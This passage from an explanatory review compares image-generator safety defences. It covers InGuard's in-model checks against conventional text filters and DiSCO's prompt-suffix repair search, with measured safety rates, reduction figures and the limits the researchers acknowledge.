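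InGuard's safety rate was between 97.9 and 98.8 per cent, but this was clearly higher than the conventional pair's only on FLUX.2-klein. Its main advantage was that it reduced disturbance by 57.5 to 73.5 per cent.

This doesn't show that checks inside the generator recognise harm better. The conventional text filter refused every prompt rated at least medium for pornography or at least low for gore, whereas InGuard usually softened such prompts and let them continue. A service could get some of the same benefit by sending prompts that an ordinary text filter finds doubtful to a rewriter such as SPOT. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison doesn't identify how much each layer contributes. Testing the system with each layer removed in turn would show this.

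The disturbance rate also leaves out the many prompts that sound risky but happened to produce a safe picture. On Z-Image-Turbo, the text classifier and InGuard's embedding classifier both flagged about 39 per cent of all requests whose unprotected picture was safe. When the flag was for pornography or gore, the conventional text filter refused the request, while InGuard usually only changed the embeddings. The practical benefit for users may therefore be larger than the table shows, though some services would want to refuse those prompts anyway.

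### Repairing what still gets through

A service can also try to repair a picture after its other defences have failed. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that adds words to the end of a prompt until the generator produces a safe picture. The program needs no access to the generator's internal values, so it can run on top of almost any other system.

For each generator, people label 25 safe and 25 unsafe pictures as a reference. When a detector finds nudity in a new picture, a language model proposes words to add to the prompt. The program generates a rough picture from each proposal and uses CLIP to compare it with a sample of the reference pictures:

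score = ½ × average similarity to safe pictures − ½ × average similarity to unsafe pictures

A proposal with similarities of 0.62 and 0.40 scores 0.11 and ranks above one with 0.60 and 0.50, which scores 0.05. The program keeps the four best proposals and extends them, for a total of 12 added tokens. The search generates 180 rough pictures at four steps each, about as many steps in total as 14 ordinary pictures at 50 steps each.

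DiSCO reduced the share of prompts that produced unsafe pictures from 32.9 to 18.8 per cent, averaged over four attack collections, four unprotected generators and four existing defences. The proportional reduction was larger when DiSCO was added to another defence. On unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share fell from 67.1 to 46.2 per cent, a reduction of 31 per cent. With Erased Stable Diffusion, one of four defences built on the same generator, it fell from 11.7 to 4.8 per cent, a reduction of 59 per cent. The researchers suggest that the existing defence has already moved the generator towards safe pictures, so DiSCO has less left to change. In OpenAI's thinking mode, by contrast, the pictures left over from one layer were harder for the next.

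DiSCO starts only after a detector has found an unsafe picture. A service with that detector could block the picture instead, and no unsafe pictures would remain as measured by the detector. DiSCO therefore replaces some refusals with safe pictures but doesn't find harm that the detector missed. It also needs a final check, because many of its repairs fail. In a test with 340 prompts that had all produced unsafe pictures, 63.1 per cent still did after DiSCO. Adding random words left 73.2 per cent unsafe, so much of the improvement didn't depend on choosing the words carefully.

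The added words sometimes change the subject as well. The researchers report that DiSCO occasionally brings in things common in the generator's training data, such as the Minions from the animated films. Those pictures contain no nudity, but the Minions are among the five sets of characters that InGuard forbids.
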